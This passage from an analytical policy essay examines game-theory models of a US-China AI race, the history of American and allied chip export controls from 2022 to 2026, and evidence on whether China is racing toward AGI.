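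### The government that keeps its word

The model's most important omission is the loss to a government that honours the agreement while the other cheats. This loss is also *V*, but the formula for detection covers only the other government's incentive to cheat.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by the Texas A&M University economist Gan, models a pause in AI development with the same threshold. Its illustrative payoffs are 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for undetected cheating and 1.0 for an open race, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 32 per cent. At that rate, a government that cheated anyway would still go undetected 68 per cent of the time, so the threshold offers little reassurance to a country that expects subjugation if it loses.

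An honest government can sign an agreement or stay out and race. Inspectors catch 70 per cent of cheating, and an open race is worth 0. If the government signs and the other side complies, it gets 30. If the other side cheats, the government has a 30 per cent chance of losing 100 and otherwise returns to the open race, for an average of −30. Signing is therefore better only if it thinks the other side is at least 50 per cent likely to comply. With *V* at 40 instead of 100, the threshold is 29 per cent. The race narrative so discourages agreement in two ways, by making cheating more tempting and by making honest governments demand more trust. Fear of the technology again has the opposite effect. With *V* at 100 and an open race worth −50, staying out is so bad that the honest government would sign if it thought the other side was at least 16 per cent likely to comply.

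Detection also deters cheating only if the victim would resume the race in response. If *V* is 100 and an open race is worth −50, the victim would race, because losing would be worse. If *V* is 40, it would rather lose than race, and a rival who knew this could cheat openly. Moderate fear of the rival can therefore help sustain an agreement.

In the most dangerous of Gan's scenarios, an open race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leading country would rather keep waiting than restart the race in response to cheating, so no amount of monitoring deters a cheat. The threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of joint pause, when safety research has made a race more survivable. Supporters of an agreement can therefore achieve only a limited amount by making governments more afraid of AI, unless the same fear also keeps the rival from cheating.

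Two other omissions are time and money. Gan assumes that countries keep adding computing power during a pause, so a secret project started later would catch up faster. In the main example, the leader has 12 months to respond to a project started at the beginning of the pause, but less than six to respond to one started two years in. Inspectors therefore have to work faster and faster, which costs more, and after about 19 months the agreement is no longer worth the expense. The 19-month figure depends on cost assumptions that Gan acknowledges have no evidence behind them, but a fixed standard of detection would probably become too weak in any long pause.

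### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma is better known as a stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's parable about hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. In a stag hunt, each country prefers to hold back if the other will, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each does better by racing, whatever the other does.

With *W* at 100, *R* at 30 and no inspectors, the model above is a prisoner's dilemma. It becomes a stag hunt if inspectors catch more than 70 per cent of cheating, or if a secret project is likely enough to end in catastrophe.

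Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for RAND, work out where one game becomes the other. Two countries each choose to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate and pay less attention to the risks. The first to get there receives *A* and the other receives a smaller amount, *B*. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both bear a shared cost, *K*, for the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

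(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *K*

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival does not. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 16, and mutual restraint is stable only if the harm from the shared danger is greater than 16. A narrative in which the loser gets almost nothing puts *B* near 0 and raises the gain to nearly 20.

In Abraham and colleagues' model, a mutual race remains stable however large *K* is, because once one country accelerates, both bear the whole cost and the other may as well accelerate too. This result depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger, and they say relaxing it would change the game. Fear of the technology makes an agreement possible, but each government still needs grounds to believe the other will keep it, which is why they emphasize verification so heavily.

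They also consider a race over many rounds, with some chance in each that AGI arrives. Suppose that when it does, a country that accelerated alone gains 16 and loses 12, for a net gain of 4. If AGI has an even chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable only if its payoff is at least 4 higher than that of accelerating in every round without AGI. If the chance is one in ten, the difference only has to be about 0.4. Agreements are therefore harder to sustain in a race that people expect to end in 2028 than in a long contest for the same prize. But this result depends on restraint having a higher payoff than accelerating until AGI arrives, which is doubtful in an industry where faster companies win customers. A threat to race permanently after any cheating would ease that requirement, but it has little effect if AGI is about to arrive.

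*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, offers a simpler test that assumes the rival holds back. A country can then leave superintelligence unbuilt, or build it alone and either win or cause a catastrophe. If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, building makes sense up to a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe. The limit falls to 10 per cent if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. How bad it would be to lose to the rival doesn't affect the limit, because the country can't lose under either option. That reasoning is correct for this comparison, but fear of losing still determines how much trust a government needs before it holds back. A reader objected that the winner's prize might be at least as large as the loss from catastrophe, which would put the limit back at 50 per cent or higher.

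Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, call AI competition a stag hunt for a different reason. One person's use of a freely available model doesn't stop anyone else from using it, so countries can share the benefits. Their "stag" is partly avoiding mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the other, and partly the gains from commerce. This is a good argument for an incident hotline but a weaker one for limits on superintelligence, because two countries cannot both have military supremacy, even if they can share a model. A game is a stag hunt only if the players rank cooperating above winning alone, and people who believe in the race rank winning alone first.

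Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, keep the two fears apart by giving each its own variable. The winner's advantage runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes all. The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence is a multiple of the value of winning. They assume that a country that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. For two equally capable countries that are fairly sure what superintelligence requires, their formulas give these results:

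| Winner's advantage | How bad catastrophe must be for a country to pause if its rival pauses | How bad it must be for a country to pause even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.6 times as bad as winning is good | 8.9 times |
| 0.7 | 0.8 times | 5.9 times |

For values between the two figures in each row, the game is a stag hunt, in which both a joint pause and a race are stable. If the perceived prize is 30 per cent smaller, a joint pause requires half as much fear of the technology.

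*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the two countries sabotage each other. Adding "wonder weapons" to the model makes the rivalry worse, while adding risks that threaten everybody could create conditions for cooperation. These models all assume governments that weigh costs and benefits in much the same way, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their assumptions differed.

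### Enmity as a ratio of two fears

Several of these papers build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which appeared in *AI & Society* in 2016. In its model, *n* teams cannot stop racing and can choose only their level of safety, *s*, from 0 to 1. Chance sets each team's capability between 0 and *μ*. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the others, so at *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

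Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the cut also adds danger in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The team stops cutting when the two effects balance, at *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*. This gives

*s* = *μ*/(*en*), and a disaster risk of 1 − *μ*/(*en*)

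as long as *μ* is less than *en*. Otherwise every team takes full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for better-informed teams. With two teams and *μ* = 1, the risks of disaster are:

| What the teams know | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

In the model, less enmity between teams always means less risk. More surprisingly, teams that know nothing about capabilities are the safest, because a team that finds itself behind, or only just ahead, has a reason to cut corners. This suggests that rivals who are still racing may become more reckless if they learn how close the race is. It is not an argument against inspecting compliance with a pause, since the model doesn't include an agreement.

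The model measures enmity as the gap in value between winning and losing to a rival, divided by the gap between winning and disaster. If a government values winning at 100 and both a rival's victory and a disaster at −100, its enmity is 200/200, or 1. If it then lowers its value for disaster to −300, its enmity falls to 200/400, or 0.5, even though it still values a rival's victory at −100. In the top row of the table, this change alone cuts the risk from 50 per cent to zero.

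The model caps enmity at 1, but people's enmity can be higher. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a passage in which Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They warn that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. More evidence that AI is dangerous may have very little effect on officials who think that way.

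### Whose beliefs count

*V* and *W* can change independently, because *V* is what allied ministers fear and *W* is what leaders in Washington and Beijing think they could win. If the race narrative convinced a Dutch minister but not Xi Jinping, the Dutch might enforce at *V* = 100 while China kept an agreement at *W* = 40, with only a 25 per cent chance of detection. Abraham and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that both countries see the same risks and rewards, an assumption they list among their model's limitations.

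Separating the two is harder for Washington, because it leads the coalition and would also have to keep the agreement. American officials might privately put *W* at 40 while telling allies in speeches that the winner will dominate the world. Chinese negotiators hear those speeches too, and they have to judge whether America would cheat. If they think the speeches are sincere, they will insist on inspections of American data centres strong enough to deter a government that puts *W* at 100.

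## Whether fear of China has held the chip controls together

If enforcement depends on belief in a race, the chip controls should tighten when that belief grows and weaken when it fades. The United States has tightened and loosened them several times since 2022, which gives proposition A a rough test. Under A, the belief is necessary for the controls but not necessarily sufficient, so the evidence against A would have to be a tightening that happened when the belief was weak.

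### October 2022, before ChatGPT

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China AI chips above a set combination of processing power and connection speed. This blocked Nvidia's A100 and H100, then its best products. The rules also covered machines for making advanced chips and required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make such chips. The department said China was using such technology to build advanced weapons, improve military decision-making and commit human rights abuses, and didn't mention AGI.

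Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had given a reason that sounded more like a race. He said the United States used to aim to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but in advanced chips it now needed "as large of a lead as possible". He was describing a contest for advantage with no finish line or single winner. ChatGPT was two months from release, and few members of Congress were talking about superintelligence. Some officials, including Jason Matheny, had long worried about much more powerful AI, but the administration publicly defended the controls as a military precaution.

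The most important tightening on record therefore came when the idea that the AI race would have one decisive winner was much weaker than it is now. This counts against A if A is about the belief that the winner takes everything, but not if it is about the Chinese military, which many people feared in 2022.

### Why the Dutch and Japanese joined

In October 2022 the United States barred American toolmakers from selling their best machines to China's advanced chip factories, but the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron could still sell theirs. American officials spent the next few months pressing the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict those sales too. Liesje Schreinemacher, the Dutch trade minister, said in November that her country would not simply copy the American measures. In January 2023 Biden received the Japanese and Dutch prime ministers at the White House, and by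 the end of the month the three governments had reached a deal, which they did not publish.

After American lobbying, the Netherlands had kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019. From September 2023 it also required licences for the better models of the previous generation. Japan had begun requiring licences for 23 kinds of equipment that July. Neither government named China as the target. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament that she wanted to keep Dutch goods out of foreign weapons, avoid long-term strategic dependence and preserve Dutch technological leadership. Her Japanese counterpart, Yasutoshi Nishimura, talked about preventing military use and said the rules were not aimed at any particular country.

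Ministers who expect Chinese retaliation have good reason not to say they fear China, so their silence about a race is weak evidence that they don't. The Japanese and Dutch governments both saw China as a threat. Japan's security strategy of December 2022 called China Japan's greatest strategic challenge, and Dutch intelligence considered China the greatest threat to Dutch economic security, largely because of technology theft.

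The timing of the controls suggests that the Dutch government did not think Chinese AI endangered its survival, because it gave Chinese factories most of a year to stock up. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third. ASML said it was mostly filling old orders for less advanced factories, which is plausible. But the Dutch government could see the sales figures and still did not hurry to restrict exports.

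Washington could also compel its allies, because it could impose American controls on their companies if they did not write their own. Its foreign direct product rule can require American licenses for goods that foreign companies make with American technology. In 2020 Washington used the rule to make TSMC stop manufacturing chips for Huawei. The rule can also reach ASML, because many of its machines use light sources from San Diego. In December 2024 the United States extended the rule to more foreign chipmaking equipment. It exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had similar controls of their own, but not South Korea or Taiwan.

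### The H20, banned and then unbanned

Nvidia responded to the 2022 rules by selling China versions of its chips with slower connections. The Commerce Department banned those sales in October 2023, so Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fall just below the new limits.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, and President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. Less than three months later his administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion. No other episode fits the claim that fear of China has held the controls together as well as this one, because fear of losing a race rose sharply and the government soon accepted a large commercial loss. But Trump also raised tariffs on Chinese goods above 100 per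 cent in the same month as the H20 decision, and he might have restricted the chip as part of that trade war even without DeepSeek.

In July the administration promised to license the H20 after all. Talk of a race continued, and the White House published *Winning the Race* about a week later. The new factor was China's April restriction on exports of rare earths and the magnets made from them, which had left American carmakers running short. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the H20 restriction as a negotiating chip in the trade talks, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said lifting it was part of the agreement on magnets. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also lobbied Trump in person. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

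On 29 September that year, the Commerce Department extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. China responded with broad new controls on rare earths. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October, each government suspended its new measure for a year. This was the second time the administration had given up controls because China could hurt American factories, even though it talked constantly about beating China.

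### H200s for a 25 per cent fee

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, provided that the American government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they pass through the United States for testing on their way to China. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government arranged to collect its share as an import tariff when the chips enter the country. The formal rule followed in January. It required case-by-case licensing and capped Chinese sales of each chip at half of its American sales.

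Talk of an AI race was louder than it had been in 2022. Two weeks before the announcement, Trump had signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to use AI in science. The order compared the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. On the day of the announcement, the Justice Department revealed a case against people accused of smuggling $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Nicholas Ganjei, the federal prosecutor whose office was handling the case, said that "the country that controls AI technology will control the future". The chips in the case included the model that the president had decided to let Nvidia sell.

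The fee gave the US government a share of Nvidia's sales to China, so the government would lose revenue if it enforced the controls. Taking that share also strengthened the allies' complaint about the H200 licences.

Nvidia also won in Congress that month. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones for advanced chips. Nvidia lobbied against the act with White House support, and the final bill left it out, as Faisal recounts. Jim Banks, the Republican senator behind the act, says the company spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists.

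Even so, the loosening did not extend to Nvidia's newest products. Trump has repeatedly backed keeping Blackwell chips and their successors, Vera Rubin, from China, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *Congress moves towards tightening restrictions on AI chip sales to China* (2026). Nvidia stood to profit from those sales too. Fear of China is the most likely reason the president refused his friend's company its most valuable request.

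### Smuggled chips and rented ones

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. Yet in 2025 the Commerce Department had only one export-control officer stationed abroad to cover all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Enforcing a rule costs more than passing it, but American leaders could have paid for a few more officers if they believed that losing the race meant subjugation. Their failure to do so suggests that many of them believed it less firmly than they said, or that they liked announcing controls more than paying for inspectors.

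Nvidia long maintained that nobody was diverting its best chips to China. At the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Huang publicly acknowledged the smuggling for the first time, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He also said he learned in 2024 that the government was investigating whether Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore that had bought Nvidia's chips, was diverting chips to China. Nvidia put the company on its "no-sell" list in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

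Renting chips abroad has mostly been legal, because the rules restrict where chips go. In November 2026, when Congress looked likely to act, Chinese AI companies tried to rent more capacity abroad before the rules changed, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). That month, the Commerce Department issued a rule as a first step towards denying Chinese companies access to chip clusters large enough to train advanced models. According to Al-Eqtisadiah, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed it to do so.

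Oddly, the department in charge of the controls needed directing. Lawmakers had criticised Lutnick because the administration would not blacklist dozens of Chinese companies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Bessent on AI chip curbs* that the New York Times had also linked his family's firm to a Malaysian data centre that may serve the Chinese company Tencent. The link doesn't establish that the firm influenced his decisions. But senators had been complaining about remote access well before November. According to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*, Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Intelligence Committee, wrote that he had warned the administration about it "from the start".

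### Export controls on an American company's models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department cited a possible jailbreak, a way of getting round the safeguards that stop the models from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone until 1 July. According to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), the order was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips.

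The race narrative explains this episode badly. The order took America's best models off the world market, which anyone who wanted to win by market share would oppose. It also treated Dutch and Chinese engineers exactly the same. Fear of what the models could do in anyone's hands explains the order better, so the United States accepted commercial harm because it feared the technology, though for less than three weeks.

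The order also reflected badly on the denial coalition. Amodei's plan for holding the coalition together depends on rewarding allies with access to the best American AI, and Washington had just withdrawn that access without warning. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model and advertised it as free of borders. Sakana, a leading Japanese laboratory, promoted its own model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser say that none of this was a coincidence, but such models can't be trained overnight, so the order can have affected only the marketing and perhaps the release dates. Sakana's marketing still matters because a company in an allied country was presenting American controls as a reason to buy elsewhere.

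Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that the order locked most engineers at American laboratories out of their own flagship models, since up to 70 per cent of the technical staff are foreign-born. This is an overstatement, because many foreign-born engineers are American citizens. They argue more convincingly that foreign governments learned how quickly they could lose access.

### The Nvidia affair and the four bills

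*Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as questions swirl about Megaspeed* (2026) reports that news broke in early November 2026 of a relationship between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. According to the article, American authorities suspect her of spying for the Chinese government, which Beijing denies. It says Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November and Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later, and it quotes Trump as saying there was "no reason to believe" that his return endangered national security. It also says the United States has blacklisted Megaspeed and its affiliates.

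Congress already had four bills that would tighten the controls:

| Bill | What it would do | Where it stood on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and restrict remote access | Negotiators have agreed to include it in the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or stock monitoring for advanced AI chips sold abroad | The same |
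| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment | The same |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres | Not among the three; the AI Overwatch Act covers some of the same ground |

None of the first three is law yet. Unnamed people told Bloomberg that House and Senate leaders had already accepted them when Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December. Negotiators had not yet published the final text. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, and Trump has to sign it. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign because he wants the military spending and money for the war with Iran. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI,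 put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing as high as 65 per cent.

These bills predate the scandal. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the first three earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026). By mid-July they were due to go into the Senate's defence bill, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Senate Democrats were already pressing Trump over export controls when he met Xi in September, Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports.

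But the Gain AI Act was in the Senate's bill, and negotiators still removed it during the final bargaining between the two chambers, when the White House usually asks for changes. The three 2026 bills have now come through that stage with only minor amendments. In both years, Banks led the effort, the same president was friendly with the same chief executive, and politicians talked about the race just as much.

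The scandal is the most obvious difference. Before the hearing, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that supports the bills, told Reuters that the White House was the remaining hurdle and that siding with Nvidia against Congress would now be damaging. By 24 November Republicans were talking about a majority large enough to override a veto. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said a consensus was developing. Nvidia also changed its behaviour. An industry group that includes Nvidia had argued that tracking chips might not be technically possible, but on 30 November Nvidia said it would require many of its foreign cloud customers to use tracking software.

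Since 2025, prosecutors had also brought more smuggling cases, and Elizabeth Warren, the Banking Committee's senior Democrat, was preparing to lead it in the next Congress. The administration had not turned against Nvidia. According to Mollman and Feldman, Huang told senators that Trump had called him twice while he was out of his job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board about his return. Congress was overruling Trump, who used the race narrative as freely as any senator did.

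Fear of China still motivated the bills and most of the votes for them, but the scandal apparently made opposing them too embarrassing.

### Pressing the allies over machines

The MATCH Act is the bill that matters most to the rest of the coalition. It would have American officials first negotiate with the main allies, who would get 150 days to align their controls with Washington's. If the allies did not, the administration would have to apply American controls to their companies' equipment. An early version would also have stopped ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the amended bill would let it do so with American permission.

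Agreeing to end servicing is a substantial concession. Lithography machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so a ban could gradually disable ones that Chinese factories bought legally years ago. ASML would lose the service income, and its customers elsewhere might worry that a future American law would cut off service for their machines too.

The act is itself evidence about why allies enforce. If the Dutch and Japanese governments feared Chinese AI as much as Washington says they should, nobody would need to threaten them into matching American rules. Their past conduct suggests mixed motives:

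- **The Netherlands** has accepted successive American requests but insists on making its own decisions. In 2024 Dick Schoof, then prime minister, said that his government would take ASML's economic interests into account when Washington asked for limits on servicing.
- **Japan** fears China's military more than the Netherlands does, but is also more exposed to retaliation. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had threatened severe economic consequences if Japan tightened its controls further, and that Toyota worried about losing access to critical minerals.
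- **South Korea** has mostly sought exemptions. Samsung and SK Hynix rely on American permission to equip their factories in China. The United States withdrew their open-ended permission in 2025 and replaced it with yearly approvals, so Seoul now has to stay on good terms with Washington every year.

Allies that enforce the controls to avoid penalties tend to do little more than the rules require. TSMC stopped making chips for Huawei after the American order of 2020, but in 2024 investigators found a TSMC chip inside a Huawei AI processor, apparently because another Chinese company had placed the order. TSMC said that it had complied with the rules and stopped supplying the customer. If TSMC had feared Huawei's AI, it might have asked earlier who so many large AI chips were for.

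Penalties and fear can also work together. A penalty only has to cover the gap between the sales an ally would lose and what the ally expects to gain from enforcement. So American threats work better on a government that is already somewhat afraid of China, even if it doesn't believe that the winner of an AI race would rule the world. This may be why Japan and the Netherlands agreed to the controls within months in 2023.

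The United States has also made its rules hard to rely on by loosening them in 2025 and then moving to tighten them in 2026. An ally that shuts down a line of business to satisfy Washington cannot be sure that Washington won't license the same business to an American company a year later.

### Threat, money and scandal

The record since 2022 does not follow the volume of race talk.

| Decision | Direction | Race talk beforehand | What else had changed |
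|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 2022 | Tighter | Present, but little about superintelligence | Officials wanted a larger military lead |
| Dutch and Japanese controls, 2023 | Tighter | Rising in America, nearly absent from the ministers' reasons | American pressure |
| H20 ban, April 2025 | Tighter | Louder after DeepSeek's R1 | A trade war |
| H20 licences, July 2025 | Looser | Loud | Shortages of magnets, and lobbying |
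| H200 licences, December 2025 | Looser | Loud | A trade truce, lobbying and a fee for the government |
| Controls on Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Tighter, then reversed | Loud | A possible jailbreak |
| Chip bills, late 2026 | Tighter, if they pass | Loud | The Nvidia scandal |

The H20 ban, which lasted three months, was the only policy change that clearly followed a jump in fear of losing the race. From the summer of 2025, talk of the race stayed common while policy both tightened and loosened. Because that talk barely changed, it can't explain the policy changes, although it may have made some of them possible.

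The military threat from China explains why the controls exist, why both parties support them and why Blackwell chips stayed off the Chinese market even when the controls were loosest. It can't explain why an administration that talked about the threat licensed the H20 and the H200. Commercial interest explains those decisions much better, along with the Dutch delays and the softer rules on servicing. But if commercial interest alone had decided policy, Nvidia would have been selling Blackwells in China too.

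Scandal and coercion explain the timing. American pressure came just before the allied controls, Chinese pressure just before the H20's return, and the Nvidia affair just before the breakthrough in Congress. Scandals and threats can change policy quickly, but they depend on concerns that governments already have. The most plausible account of the record is that fear of the Chinese military keeps a basic level of control in place, while commercial interests keep weakening it and an occasional shock strengthens it again.

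None of this requires a race with a single winner. Governments also control exports to countries that nobody thinks are winning at AI. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States, the European Union, Japan and South Korea all restricted chip sales to Russia, and American law bars exports there for military use. Ukrainian investigators have since found a small Nvidia computer inside a Russian cruise missile, as Talking Points Memo notes, so chips get past those controls too. Russia was a far smaller market than China and had just started a war, so its case shows only that fear of an enemy's weapons can unite a coalition when the lost sales are moderate. Someone who thinks the controls on China need the race narrative has to argue that governments would accept the larger lost sales only if they had a greater fear.

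That argument may be right for some legislators. In Hendrix's transcript of the hearing, Scott called the race a "global battle this country must win", and he might have been slower to approve the bills if he had seen China as an ordinary military rival. Warren supports the same bills without that belief, and enough of her colleagues might too. No vote has separated the two groups, because every proposal since 2022 has had the same target.

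If the defence bill passes, the controls will depend less on shifting beliefs. Trump could license the H20 and the H200 because his own administration could change the regulations that restricted them. The AI Overwatch Act would keep the ban on Blackwell-class chips in place until at least mid-2028, and a president who wanted to trade it for magnets would first have to persuade Congress.

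## Whether China is racing, and whether American talk has made it race

The case for chip controls and the case against race talk both depend on what China is doing. If the Chinese government is already racing to build superintelligence, the critics' warning that American talk could start a race comes too late. If it isn't, it matters whether American words or actions are pushing it to start.

### What the government has planned

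American alarm began with the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017, in which China's State Council (its cabinet) set out to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The plan was about research and industry, and China could meet goals of that kind without building any particular system before the United States did.

Later plans focus more on using AI than inventing it. In *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "AI+" Initiative* (2025), the State Council told ministries and provinces to spread AI through six areas, including science, industry and public administration. It wants more than 70 per cent adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Transformer calls AI+ the most comprehensive blueprint for China's AI strategy and says it does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

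The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, mentions AGI only as something whose "development paths" China will "explore". The Chinese term also translates as "general-purpose AI", which sounds less ambitious. The plan has a chapter on supplying computing power, algorithms and data, followed by one on putting the technology to use. In November China Central Television (2026) reported that the state planning agency intends to let practical uses drive technical innovation.

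The government still takes competition seriously. 中国电子报 (2026), an electronics industry newspaper, says global competition has shifted from model performance to whole industrial ecosystems, and urges China to take the lead in applying AI. The Five-Year Plan also backs research on new model architectures and core algorithms, according to AI News' *China's five-year plan details the targets for AI deployment* (2026). China is competing hard, partly at the frontier. But the American argument about a decisive prize depends on China trying to reach AGI first, and the published plans don't show that.

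The way China distributes its chips doesn't suggest a race to AGI either. A government that wanted to get there first by the American method of training ever larger models would probably gather its scarce chips into one or two projects. Transformer finds no concerted move to do so. Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026) gives the official total for AI computing capacity at the end of June as 2,185 exaflops, where one exaflop is a quintillion calculations per second. If that counts 16-bit calculations, as Chinese statistics usually do, it equals the rated output of about 2.2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. But this national total doesn't show how much of that capacity could be used together on a single model.

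### What the companies want and can afford

The heads of several Chinese AI companies are more ambitious than the plans. The leaders of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) have talked about pursuing AGI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a forum post about Chinese reactions to the November summit, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "a very plain idea".

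The post's author has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. If so, they want the capability without sharing the American belief that whoever gets it first wins permanently. This difference may not matter much, since a company that builds self-training models could end up in a race to superintelligence whatever its managers call it. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that the race to AGI was mostly between American companies looks weaker now than when he made it in 2025.

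The Chinese companies have far fewer resources than the American ones. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, compared spending in testimony to a House committee in April, published as *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026). The shares of computing power below come from *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, and the last row comes from Transformer.

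| | American companies | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI compute, January 2026 | About 70% | About 10% |
| Planned investment | $650 billion in 2026 by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | More than $53 billion over three years by Alibaba |
| Money behind one developer | $13 billion from Microsoft alone for OpenAI | About $2 billion raised by Zhipu, including its stock market listing |

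Alibaba's plan comes to about $18 billion a year, roughly a ninth of the four American companies' average planned spending. The comparison is rough because other Chinese companies are investing too.

China is better placed for electricity. Chan says that in four years it has added generating capacity equal to that of the American grid. Zhou Li, a Chinese commentator, argues in *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (2026) that the industry's main constraint has shifted from chips to power. Other Chinese writers still worry about chips. *The Stronger AI Becomes, What Do We Need More?* (2026), a set of essays from a Communist Party magazine, includes Yang Jianlei's list of the country's technical bottlenecks, which puts dependence on foreigners for high-end training chips first.

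Even so, Chinese models are close behind. In April Chan put the lag at "several months or more". Zhou reports that Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in July, came fourth out of 189 models in an independent ranking, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On one cybersecurity test, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 beat both OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5. Zhou picks results that favor China, and a model can win one test while trailing in most others, but the overall ranking is stronger evidence.

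But a small gap is weak evidence that China is racing to be first, because following is cheaper than leading. Distillation makes following even cheaper, though Chan thinks it explains only part of China's progress, since American researchers recognise real innovations in the Chinese papers.

The Chinese companies' release of their best models is more revealing. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu all published the weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) of the models Zhou describes, so any American laboratory could download and study them. This is some evidence that China doesn't expect a lead in AI to bring military dominance, since a country that did would be unlikely to give its models away. The companies are still behind, though, and free models win them customers for now. They could stop publishing if they got ahead.

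### Other races

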